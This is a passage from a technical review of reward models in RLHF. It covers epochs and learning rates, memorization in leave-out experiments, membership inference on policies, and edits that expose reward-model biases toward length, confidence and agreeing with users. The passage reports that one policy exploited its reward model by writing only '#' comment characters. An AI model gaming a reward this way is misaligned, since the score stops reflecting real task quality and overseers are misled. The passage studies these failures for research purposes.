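| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | Tulu | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

Two epochs beat one in four of the five recipes, and three epochs never beat two. Elsewhere in the paper, two reward models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1, so the gains of 1.1 and 0.3 in the last two rows may be noise. The gains of about 3 points at the lower learning rates and the losses at the highest are less likely to be noise.

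Malik and colleagues also note that eight of their eighteen best models had trained for two epochs. These eighteen are the top scorers for each combination of starting model and training data. If they had tried one and two epochs equally often and both worked equally well, about nine of the eighteen would have trained for two epochs. The count suggests that a second epoch is usually harmless, but not that it is better.

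### Effects on the policy

A reward model's accuracy matters mainly for its effect on a policy, which Malik and colleagues also tested. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO and evaluated the resulting policies on nine benchmark tasks. The starting model averaged 54.1 on these tasks. They also used the reward models for best-of-16 sampling on seven benchmark tasks. The 17 reward models include four pairs whose listed settings differ only in the number of epochs.

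| Reward model | Epochs | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B RL, both datasets, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 64.8 → 68.7 | 59.9 → 59.8 | 51.7 → 52.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 → 3 | 60.0 → 59.9 | 60.1 → 59.6 | 52.2 → 51.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Tulu data, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 → 3 | 55.6 → 49.8 | 60.7 → 60.2 | 51.5 → 48.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, Skywork data, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 → 2 | 65.6 → 66.7 | 58.5 → 57.0 | 49.2 → 50.0 |

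Malik and colleagues conclude that training a reward model for several epochs does not inherently hurt the policy. Three of the four differences after PPO are at most 0.5 points, which is small given that the two reward models with the same listed settings produced policies 0.8 points apart. Still, the policy did slightly worse with the longer-trained reward model in all four pairs, including the two where the extra epoch had made the reward model more accurate. Four pairs are too few to establish that longer training hurts the policy, but they show no sign that the gains in accuracy improved it.

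Best-of-16 results moved in the same direction as accuracy each time. They dropped 3.5 points at the high learning rate because the reward model had become worse at ranking answers. Inflated margins can't explain the drop, since best-of-n uses only the order of the scores.

The PPO check is also poorly suited to detecting over-optimization. Malik and colleagues report each policy's best intermediate checkpoint across a range of settings, which hides any later decline. The check shows that extra epochs need not lower a policy's peak performance, but it doesn't show whether the decline afterward comes sooner or is steeper.

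The number of epochs also mattered much less than whether the reward model and the policy came from the same family. Of the 17 reward models, those built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest RewardBench 2 scores, but the one that scored 72.9 raised the Tulu policy only to 54.5, barely above its starting point.

### Why the results might differ

The evidence is strongest for the learning rate, because the sweep varied it while keeping the starting model and data the same. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of epochs gives a crude measure of how far training moves the weights. As this measure increases, the nine scores from the first three recipes rise to a single peak and then fall.

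| Learning rate × epochs (in millionths) | Score on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.2 |
| 2 | 60.1 |
| 3 (three epochs at 1) | 60.0 |
| 3 (one epoch at 3) | 60.0 |
| 6 | 63.5 |
| 9 | 61.9 |
| 20 | 55.6 |
| 40 | 52.9 |
| 60 | 49.8 |

Three epochs at the lowest learning rate gave the same score as one epoch at three times that rate. This suggests that a second epoch helps when the first has changed the weights too little. At the highest learning rate, even one epoch did worse than one epoch at either lower rate, so some of the damage that people attribute to repetition may come from too high a learning rate.

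This could explain Cohere's collapse, since its peak learning rate in the first stage was twice the highest rate in the sweep. But large batches usually tolerate higher learning rates, and Cohere does not say which settings produced the collapse. Ouyang and colleagues used a learning rate of 9 × 10⁻⁶, and a 50% change from that rate is too small to show whether a much lower one would have made a second epoch useful.

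The results may also disagree partly because the papers used different metrics. Ouyang and colleagues judged extra epochs by validation loss, and Malik and colleagues judged them by accuracy. Loss can rise just because a model becomes overconfident, and in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues it began to rise after one or two epochs. InstructGPT's reward model may therefore have stayed as accurate in later epochs while its loss got worse. The difference in metrics can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy fell steadily at the high learning rate in the sweep.

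Repeated prompts are another possible explanation, and InstructGPT tested their effect within one epoch by changing how it batched comparisons. Malik and colleagues' data have two answers per prompt, so the network sees each answer a second time in the second epoch. When comparisons from nine-answer rankings are shuffled, it sees each answer up to eight times in one epoch. But InstructGPT's reward model overfitted in later epochs even after the comparisons were grouped by prompt, so the data format does not explain that result.

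Dataset size does not explain well why extra epochs hurt some reward models more than others. Cohere had the most data and reports the worst outcome, although one would expect repetition to do the most harm on small datasets. In the sweep, going from two epochs to three lowered the score by 0.6 points on the 80,000 Skywork pairs and by 1.6 points on the 270,000 Tulu pairs, with the same starting model and learning rate. The difference may be noise, and the two datasets differ in more than size.

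LoRA may make extra epochs safer, but this is still conjecture. In tests of a method for regularizing a reward model's hidden states, researchers trained with LoRA on 400,000 pairs. Validation loss leveled off during the second epoch and did not improve in the third. This is consistent with the idea that LoRA limits memorization, but the researchers did not compare LoRA with full fine-tuning over several epochs. They used a different model and dataset for full fine-tuning and limited it to one epoch because they considered it more prone to overfitting.

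Benchmark scores may also overrate a model that has memorized its training data. About 70% of the prompts in RewardBench 2 are previously unreleased questions from real users, so few of them are likely to appear in the training data. The answers are less independent, because some come from Tulu 3 models and the Tulu training data also contain answers from that family. GPT-4o labeled the Tulu pairs and also helped decide which answers in the benchmark's factuality domain were correct, although a second model, Claude, had to agree. If GPT-4o and Claude make the same mistake, a reward model that learns it from GPT-4o's labels is marked correct for it. A second epoch might strengthen that error and so raise the score. No experiment here isolates this effect.

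InstructGPT's labelers often disagreed, so a second pass over their choices also repeats many accidental judgments. A single AI judge may be more consistent, which would leave fewer accidental judgments to memorize and more systematic preferences to learn. Testing this would require labeling the same pairs both ways and running the same sweep over epochs on each set of labels.

### What more comparisons add

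New comparisons give a reward model information that repeated ones can't, but accuracy improves slowly as they are added. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 comparisons of summaries. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

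Going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons doubles the data three times, which adds roughly 3.3 points. If the trend continued, another 5 points would take about 23 times as much data, or 1.5 million comparisons. The trend probably would not continue that far, because people's disagreements limit how well any model can predict their choices. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on all the data was already approaching the accuracy of a single human.

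The larger effect of model size suggests that some errors came from the pretrained network rather than a shortage of labels. Reward models built on the same small network would tend to share those errors. The evidence is only suggestive, because larger models may also learn more from each label, which would reduce chance errors too.

Across different datasets, the number of comparisons is a poor guide to accuracy. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which mainly found that much of the reward gained in RLHF comes from longer answers, also reports the accuracy of reward models trained on three datasets. Accuracy was 61.5% with 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, 70% with 100,000 pairs from technical forums, labeled by upvotes, and 80% with only 40,000 artificial pairs. The artificial pairs were generated with prompts designed to produce a good answer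 and a bad one, which probably made the difference easier to learn. Each accuracy figure therefore partly reflects how predictable that dataset's labels are.

Malik and colleagues evaluated all their reward models on the same test, which allows a fairer comparison. For all five starting models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, training on the 80,000 Skywork pairs produced average scores 0.8 to 4.0 points higher than training on the 270,000 Tulu pairs. Training on both datasets added 1.5 to 8.8 points over the better dataset alone, and using only part of either dataset made results worse. More data therefore helped, but the choice of data mattered more than the number of pairs. Skywork pairs were particularly useful for safety and for recognizing off-topic answers, and Tulu pairs for factual accuracy.

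A reward model can learn a simple preference from very few comparisons. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to judge how an AI agent played a video game. The agent had to reach one particular launch pad out of three, preferably quickly, and a program labeled the comparisons by that rule. Accuracy generally rose with the number of comparisons. Reward models that reused the agent's internal features passed 90% accuracy with about 100 comparisons, and were more accurate at every data size than ones that used random features.

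Even there, Jelley and colleagues had to add a small penalty on large weights to keep the scores of the best and worst attempts from growing too large, as the theory suggests they would. Because the labels contained no human disagreement and followed a rule that fits in one sentence, the result provides little evidence about how many comparisons a reward model needs to judge conversation.

The effect of more labels on policies is harder to measure. Ziegler and colleagues found almost no difference between policies trained with 5,000 and 20,000 labels to continue a story in a cheerful or descriptive style. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy trained with 60,000 labels to the one trained with 15,000 in 79% of cases, but preferred it to the one trained with 30,000 in only 40%. Ziegler and colleagues suspect noise, since results vary between training runs and repeating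 the runs with human judges is expensive.

Adding more labels from the same people also leaves their habits in the data. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of the groups they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the group left out with 69.6%. Most of what the models learned carried over to new people, but a small part was specific to the training labelers, and any reward model trained on those labelers' choices could pick up the same habits.

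In Ziegler and colleagues' summarization work, a shortcut used by labelers may have shaped the whole result. The policy based on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that some labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. More labels from these people would have taught the reward model to favor copying even more reliably. In the follow-up project, Stiennon and colleagues changed how they worked with labelers, giving them detailed instructions and regular feedback, and labelers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time.

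## Leave-out experiments that measure memorization

To find out which training pairs a reward model has memorized, researchers can train some models with a given pair and others without it, then compare how the two groups rank that pair. Held-out accuracy can't identify memorized pairs because it measures only how well a model ranks unseen pairs overall.

### Two probabilities and their difference

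The gap between the two groups is the measure of memorization introduced earlier, whose full name is counterfactual memorization. The seen probability is the average probability of the labeler's choice among reward models that trained on the pair, and the unseen probability is the average among those that did not. Three invented pairs show why both numbers matter.

| Pair | Seen | Unseen | Memorization |
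|---|---|---|---|
| A: the user prefers a one-word reply to a full paragraph | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| B: the user prefers a correct answer to gibberish | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| C: the user prefers an answer that most people would reject | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Reward models rank pair A correctly only if they trained on it, but they rank pair B correctly either way. Pair C has the same memorization as pair B, but reward models rank it incorrectly even after training on it, perhaps because many similar pairs are labeled the opposite way. The difference between the two probabilities can't distinguish B from C, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analyze each probability separately.

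A memorization map plots each pair's seen probability on the horizontal axis and its unseen probability on the vertical axis. Pair B is in the top right corner, pair A is near the bottom right, and pair C is below the middle. The further a pair lies below the diagonal, the more the reward models have memorized it.

*Dataset Cartography* (2020) describes an older kind of map that takes much less compute to make. It uses the mean and standard deviation of simple measures taken during training to sort examples into easy, ambiguous and hard-to-learn groups. The hard-to-learn examples are often labeling errors. But because the model trains on every example, this kind of map can't show whether the model memorized an example or learned a rule that covers it.

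### Fifty reward models on two datasets

Verhoeven and colleagues found no earlier study of memorization in reward models specifically. They used two datasets of conversations between people and chatbots, both with details about the users.

| | PRISM | COMMUNITY (English part) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | About 1,400, in 38 countries | About 770, in India and the United States |
| Preference pairs | 57,900 | 137,000 |
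| Source of answers | 21 models in the first turn, then only the model that won it | One model, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Label | A rating from 1 to 100 for each answer | The best of four answers |

For each dataset, they trained 25 reward models on different samples of users, so that 20 models trained on each pair and five did not. They left out all of a user's pairs together, because a reward model could otherwise learn that user's tastes from the remaining pairs.

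Verhoeven and colleagues built the reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, a Meta language model with about 1 billion parameters, using LoRA, which trained about 2% as many weights. The models trained for one epoch to imitate the chosen answers, then for three epochs on the preference pairs. Accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after the first of these three epochs, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on COMMUNITY, then fell to 63% and 69% by the end. Verhoeven and colleagues deliberately trained past this peak to make memorization easier to study, so their results describe overtrained reward models. Models trained for the usual single epoch would probably memorize less.

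The training loss dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, as it would if the reward models had memorized pairs from the previous epoch. Most pairs cluster in the top right corner of the map, where both probabilities are high, and few pairs have high memorization.

To find out what these pairs have in common, the researchers measured 84 features of each answer, including its length, emotional tone and politeness, and whether it refused the request. A small neural network then predicted the seen probability, the unseen probability and memorization from the differences in these features between the chosen and rejected answers, along with details such as which model wrote the answer and who the user was. The features explained 56% of the variation in the seen probability on PRISM and 63% on COMMUNITY, compared with 52% and 38% for the unseen probability, and 39% and 33% for memorization.

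Shapley values divide the difference between each prediction and the average prediction among the features. The table gives the average size of the contributions from the main groups of features, and only the relative sizes matter.

| Feature group | PRISM: seen | PRISM: unseen | PRISM: memorization | COMMUNITY: seen | COMMUNITY: unseen | COMMUNITY: memorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the answer | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 | – | – | – |
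| Strength of users' preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behavior | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| User's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

### Memory spent on easy pairs

In both datasets, the strength of users' preference predicts the seen probability much better than the unseen one. On PRISM, the seen probability rises steadily as the two ratings move apart, while the unseen probability hardly changes except at the extremes. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that reward models memorize easy pairs because widening the margin on them is a safe way to lower the training loss. Yet the models don't recognize equally clear pairs outside their training data. The researchers call this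 a misallocation of memory and argue that an ideal reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorize subtle or controversial ones.

Part of the PRISM result may come from how the researchers trained the reward models. The loss for PRISM included the difference between the user's two ratings, sorted into four steps from 0 to 1. The researchers note that Llama 2's developers used a similar term and found that it made their reward model better on clearly different answers and worse on similar ones. The COMMUNITY reward models showed the same pattern without this term, which makes the finding more credible.

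COMMUNITY has a different problem. It contains no ratings, so the researchers estimated preference strength from prompts that several users had labeled. When users disagree about the same two answers, no scores can match all their labels, so the seen probability must be lower on average, whatever the reward model memorizes.

It's also debatable whether a reward model should memorize controversial pairs. If people split evenly over two answers to a political question, the label the model memorizes depends on which user happened to answer. There is a stronger case for memorizing a pair in which one answer contains a subtle factual error.

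Policies may also learn little from easy pairs. In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) sorted prompts by the average quality of their answers and by how much that quality varied. They then trained policies directly on different thirds of UltraFeedback, using DPO or a variant called SimPO. These are the results for Llama 3 8B with SimPO on AlpacaEval, a benchmark where an AI judge compares a policy's answers with a reference model's.

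| Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Good answers of similar quality | 25.2% |
| Poor answers of similar quality | 5.2% |
| Answers of widely varying quality | 4.2% |
| Full dataset | 17.5% |

Training on pairs with an obvious winner gave the worst results, but training on pairs of similarly poor answers was almost as bad, so answer quality seems to have mattered more than the difficulty of the comparison. The advantage of pairs of similarly good answers also depended on the set-up. With DPO, they only roughly matched the full dataset on this benchmark, and with DPO on Mistral 7B, every selection scored about 7%. Lee and colleagues did not measure memorization, so their results only loosely support the idea of misallocated memory.

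### Answering models and recruitment waves

On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorization was which model had written each answer. The reward models were not shown the names of these models, but they could detect differences in style. They ranked the 21 models much as users did, with a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.85, where 1 means the same order.

When a user rejected an answer from a popular model or chose one from an unpopular model, the probability that the reward models assigned to the user's choice fell moderately if they had trained on that comparison and much further if they hadn't. The reward models had apparently learned a general preference for some models' writing and memorized the cases that went against it.

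That preference is partly justified, because some models do write better answers. It becomes a problem if a policy can copy a good model's style without matching its quality. The pattern appears throughout the dataset, so a reward model trained on a different sample of PRISM users would probably learn it too. An ensemble of such models would then share the error.

In COMMUNITY, one model wrote all the answers, so this shortcut was not available. The second-best predictor of memorization there was the user's background, mainly because reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with no education beyond secondary school. These users' English was as good as other users', and they discussed similar topics, but about nine in ten had joined in a second recruitment wave meant to bring in more people with less education.

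Verhoeven and colleagues infer that the reward models memorized something specific to this group's prompts and preferences. Noisier labels from the second wave could produce the same result, because a reward model can memorize an arbitrary choice but can't predict one it hasn't seen. The experiment does not separate these explanations, which matters because new labels would help with noise but not with a real difference in preferences that the dataset covers poorly.

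### General rules and memorized exceptions

Length and complexity contribute about twice as much to the probability that a reward model ranks a pair correctly when it hasn't trained on that pair as when it has. When the chosen answer is longer or more complex, reward models tend to rank the pair correctly without having trained on it. When the shorter answer wins, they are more likely to need training on that pair to get it right. The reward models have thus learned to prefer longer answers and memorized exceptions.

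Similarly, reward models readily predict that users prefer answers that comply with their requests, but they have to memorize cases in which users preferred a refusal. On PRISM, they also have to memorize cases in which users preferred a non-English answer.

Sycophancy did not fit this pattern. The sycophancy features contributed little overall, and reward models did worse on unseen pairs when only the chosen answer accepted the user's framing without question. The reward models therefore do not seem to have favored such answers by default in these datasets.

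A second analysis looked for features that the researchers had not chosen in advance. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents a long list of internal numbers using only a few features at a time. Here, about four of 32 features were active for each pair. They trained it on the difference between the pretrained Llama model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers, and also to predict which of four regions of the map each pair fell in. GPT-5 then described the features in words, and a smaller model checked the descriptions against a sample of pairs.

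On PRISM, pairs with high seen and unseen probabilities had long, neutral, compliant answers. Pairs with high memorization had brief chosen answers, sometimes a single word. When both probabilities were moderate, the answers often took sides on political questions. This agrees with the first analysis. On COMMUNITY, these groups of pairs differed much less clearly, probably because one model wrote all the answers.

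The general rules a reward model learns affect a policy more than the exceptions it memorizes, because the policy writes new answers. Suppose a reward model has learned that longer answers usually win, and has memorized one pair in which "Paris" beats a paragraph about Paris. The policy gets a question about the capital of Peru and tries both "Lima" and a paragraph about Lima. The memorized pair does not cover this question, so the paragraph scores higher and the policy learns to write paragraphs. Accuracy on the training pairs does not reveal the problem, because the reward model gets the memorized exceptions right.

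These rules look more like errors the reward models share than chance errors. The unseen probability is an average over five reward models trained on different samples of users, and a modest set of features predicts much of it. If each reward model made its own accidental mistakes, averaging would cancel many of them, and the features would predict little of what remained. However, the design made similar results more likely, because any two samples shared most of their users and all the reward models started from the same pretrained network.

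### Limits of the measurements

The analysis finds only associations. For example, a model's identity correlates with the length and tone of its answers, so it is uncertain how much each feature contributes. Tests that change one feature at a time, covered in the next section, come closer to showing what causes a high score.

The unseen probability is also a noisy estimate, because it averages only five reward models. If the probability for a pair typically varies by 0.2 from one model to the next, the average of five is off by about 0.09. This noise may explain some of the variation in memorization that the features could not predict. Leaving out whole users could also have made differences between users look like differences between pairs. The researchers consider this unlikely, because memorization varied far more among one user's pairs than between users.

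Verhoeven and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, using eight training runs with each pair and two without it. Both probabilities correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same groups of features ranked highest. The larger model memorized slightly more. They draw no conclusions about models with more than 10 billion parameters. They expect their findings to hold for full fine-tuning but did not test this.

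### Whether policies reproduce memorized examples

In RLHF, a policy receives only scores for its own answers, so it may not memorize what the reward model has memorized. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tested this by checking whether policies reproduced the reward model's training examples. An example counted as memorized if the policy, given the surrounding code, reproduced it with at most about 10% of the characters changed, and a control model that had never trained on the examples did not.

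Their 6,554 examples were Python programs written by Gemini Ultra, a Google language model. In just over half of the examples, they picked a random line as the completion and labeled it good. In the others, the completion was the path to a file. They replaced about half of these paths with invented ones that resembled personal information, such as a folder with someone's name. They labeled the invented paths good and the original paths bad.

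| How the examples were used | Random lines memorized | Invented file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model training, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |

The reward model had fitted its data well, since it gave clearly higher scores to the good file paths than to the bad ones. The policy picked up very little of what the reward model had learned. One likely reason is that the reward model can only reward text the policy actually writes. If the policy gives each correct token a 50% chance, it writes a particular 64-token completion about once in 18 billion billion tries.

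Methods that train the policy directly on preferences lack this barrier. Pappu and colleagues also tested one such method, IPO, an alternative to DPO, on Google's Gemma models. The 2-billion-parameter model memorized 18.2% of the random lines, and the 7-billion-parameter model memorized 19.5%. Both memorized only 0.6% of the file-path examples.

The policy did find a regularity in the reward model's data when Pappu and colleagues weakened the KL penalty to a coefficient of 0.005. It ended up writing only "#", the character that starts a comment in Python. Comments made up 40 to 50% of the lines in the programs with random completions, and all those completions were labeled good. The researchers suspect that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores. When they trained a reward model on the file paths alone, the policy still showed no memorization under the same weak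 penalty.

The "#" policy exploited a rule that the labels suggested across thousands of examples, rather than reproducing any particular example. Retraining the reward model on the same labels would probably teach it the same rule. Pappu and colleagues also found very little memorization of reward-model data with larger models, another code dataset and ordinary conversations, so the low rate was not limited to the Python programs.

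### Traces in a policy's probabilities

A policy may retain traces of a preference pair without reproducing it. Membership inference tests for these traces by predicting whether a given example was in the training data. Researchers usually report the probability that the method scores a random training example higher than a random unseen one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, built such a test for preference pairs. For each answer, they divide its probability under the trained policy by its probability under a reference model, usually the model before preference training. They then subtract the rejected answer's ratio from the chosen answer's. A large difference suggests that the policy was trained on the pair.

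On questions and answers from Stack Exchange, the test scored between 0.90 and 0.93 on seven policies trained with DPO, and between 0.52 and 0.54 on policies trained with PPO and a reward model. In a detailed comparison of the two methods on Mistral 7B, the PPO policy got a higher average reward than the DPO policy, so the test's lower scores on PPO policies were not simply due to PPO teaching them less.

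On their second task, writing positive film reviews, the test scored about 0.7 to 0.8 on DPO versions of GPT-2, but only 0.50 to 0.56 on three larger models. Mistral 7B learned to tell chosen from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy within a fifth of an epoch. Positive sentiment is a simple rule, so a capable model can learn it with little memorization of individual pairs.

Later work shows that traces also depend on the amount of data. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with DPO for one epoch on 260,000 pairs. Twelve detection methods scored between 0.43 and 0.55, close to chance. In a separate test on models trained to imitate example answers, one method's average score fell from 0.80 with 10,000 training examples to 0.50 with 100,000. Feng and colleagues got their highest scores by comparing the chosen answer with the rejected one. None of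 the twelve methods does this, so a pair-level test might still have found traces.

*Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) applies the test by Feng and colleagues to DPO policies trained on conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset. Differentially private fine-tuning, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, did not reduce the traces enough. Training on synthetic preference pairs brought the test's performance close to random guessing.

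Reinforcement learning can still make a policy memorize some of its prompts, which it answers repeatedly during training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that a policy trained with PPO on math problems reproduced some of them word for word. The probability of the policy generating some problems rose from about 10⁻¹¹ before training to 10⁻⁵ after. In a separate test on a model trained to imitate example answers, comparing texts by meaning revealed at least ten times as much memorized material as comparing them by characters. The character-based test by Pappu and colleagues may therefore have missed looser copies.

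Two studies of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program, not a reward model, checks the answers, also found traces of training data in the policy. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) detects training prompts from changes in how the policy responds to them. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) finds a much weaker trace than after training on the correct answers themselves, and attributes this to a reward that never refers to the text of the target answer. A learned reward model's scores do depend on the answers in its training data, so the low rates in the code experiments are more direct evidence that policies rarely memorize individual preference examples through a reward model.

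## Tests that show which spurious features raise the score

The leave-out experiments suggested that reward models learn general rules, such as "longer answers usually win", but these experiments could only find associations. A more direct test is to change one property of an answer without changing its correctness, then check whether the score changes. If adding bullet points raises the score, for example, the reward model favors bullet points.

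### Changing one property at a time

Correlations over existing answers can't isolate a feature's effect, because a long answer may score well because it is long, because it is more complete or because a better model wrote it. Editing answers to change the feature can even show an effect in the opposite direction. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested a leading reward model that Skywork built on Llama 3.1 8B. Its scores correlated positively with length (0.27) across the answers in RewardBench 2. Yet lengthening correct answers to math problems made the model more likely to rank them below wrong ones.

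A language model usually makes the edits for these tests, and it may also fix typos or smooth the style, which could change the score too. To control for this, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add a feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, because GPT-4o's habits affect both.

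*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measures how much an edit changes the margin between the chosen and rejected answers, and whether it flips the preference. Suppose the chosen answer leads by 1.2 points, and removing the bold text shrinks the lead to 0.3. The margin has changed by 0.9, but the ranking is the same. If the lead falls to −0.2 instead, the preference flips.

### Comparing reward models with people

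Bharadwaj and colleagues tested five features: length, list formatting, jargon, agreeableness toward the user and vagueness. For each, they made 100 pairs of answers and asked three people to pick the better answer in each pair. They compared the majority vote with the choices of four reward models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same Skywork data.

On average, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. The models chose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. They chose the answer with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people, so they penalized jargon much less than people did. They chose the vaguer answer about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from people's on more than half of those pairs.

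The reward models were closer to people on the other two features. They chose the list 89.5% of the time, about as often as people did, and chose the more agreeable answer slightly less often than people. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose the agreeable answer 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The 39.4% probably overstates the reward models' errors, because the human votes were noisy. The reported agreement rate for length implies that all three voters agreed on only about 16% of pairs. Three people flipping coins would agree on 25%, although tie votes may explain some of the shortfall. The overall rates, such as 60.1% against 33.7%, are more informative than the pair-by-pair disagreement. The vagueness questions needed expert knowledge, so the researchers voted themselves, which makes that comparison less independent.

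### Holding correctness fixed

Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one built on DeBERTa, a small pretrained network. For each grade-school math question, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect answer of similar length (184 words) and a longer version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is the short or the long version.

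The DeBERTa model did no better than chance when the answers had similar lengths, but usually picked the correct answer when it was longer. Several of the newer models instead did worse when the correct answer was longer. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of correct answers also lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, every reward model preferred the confident one. Changing the position of the correct answer among the options caused deviations of 2 to 28%.

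One test of agreement with the user added the user's own suggestion to prompts whose answers a reward model already ranked correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored the answer that matched it between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. The DeBERTa model had the highest rate, but when the suggestion was correct, it favored the matching answer only 60.2% of the time, even though it had ranked all those answers correctly without a suggestion. Part of its apparent sycophancy may therefore be instability. A reward model from the Allen Institute for AI favored the matching answer for 58.3% of wrong suggestions and 99.6% of correct ones, which looks much more like sycophancy.

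### Rewrites that should not matter

In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) applied 28 changes to the prompts and answers in RewardBench and tested ten leading reward models. The changes included adding quotation marks, introducing typos, paraphrasing the text and renaming variables in code. Because a change might make an answer slightly worse, in most cases they applied it to both answers and checked whether the ranking stayed the same. Both large and small reward models lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. Among the seven models that output a score, the one with the best original accuracy lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes.

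Some of reward models' accuracy on RewardBench's math pairs came from a preference for boxed results, because of a flaw in the benchmark. In every pair, the correct answer boxes its result, while the wrong answer puts it under an "Answer" heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy dropped from over 95% to as little as 73%.

Paraphrasing alone lowered the accuracy of a reward model that the researchers trained themselves by 5 to 12 percentage points, depending on the type of question, while all the changes together lowered it by 9 to 21 points. Errors under paraphrase don't necessarily favor any particular feature, so they are harder for a policy to exploit than a consistent preference for a format.

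Liu and colleagues tested style more broadly with RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs correct answers with subtly wrong ones. They trained a reward model from the 4-billion-parameter language model Qwen3-4B. It scored the correct answer higher 91.3% of the time when that answer had the more elaborate style, but only 41.3% when the wrong answer did. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the figures were 90.3% and 49.8%.

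A much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, had the same weakness. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) report 92.8% and 52.4% for it in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*.

### Letting a model propose the features

All these tests start from features that researchers already suspected. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) automated the search. A language model reads two answers and proposes reasons why one scored higher, for example that it repeats more of the user's context. A second language model adds that behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes only if these edits raise the lower score and reduce the higher one. *RewardExplainer* then used the results to train the first model to propose better explanations.

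After this training, 38 to 48% of the explanations passed, depending on the reward model and the language model proposing them, compared with 35 to 38% of GPT-4o's. If each edit were equally likely to raise or lower the score, 25% would pass by chance. Most explanations failed even after training, so a plausible explanation of why an answer scored well needs testing before anyone relies on it.

From 50 pairs scored by a reward model built on Mistral 7B, the method identified six suspicious preferences:

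- padding that adds no content
- formal, polished wording
- repeating the user's context
- adding neighboring topics that the user did not ask about
- more definite wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

For example, "You can expect around 70% accuracy" becomes an answer of the third type if it first repeats the earlier accuracy the user mentioned. The features favored by the last two preferences can both make an answer sound expert, even though the preferences seem to conflict. The hedge in the tests by Fein and colleagues instead makes an answer sound unsure. The list comes from one reward model and few pairs, so it works best as a set of hypotheses for larger tests.

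### The size of each effect

The evidence is weaker for exclamation marks and overlap with the prompt. Shinoda and colleagues sorted RewardBench pairs by whether the better answer had more or less of a feature, then compared the accuracy of three reward models on the two groups. They did not edit answers to test these features, so a difference in accuracy may arise because one group contains easier pairs.

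| Feature | Test | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Length, compared with people | Rewriting (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Reward models choose the longer answer 60.1% of the time, people 33.7% |
| Length, with correctness fixed | Lengthening correct math answers (Fein and colleagues) | Raises accuracy for an older model, lowers it for several newer ones |
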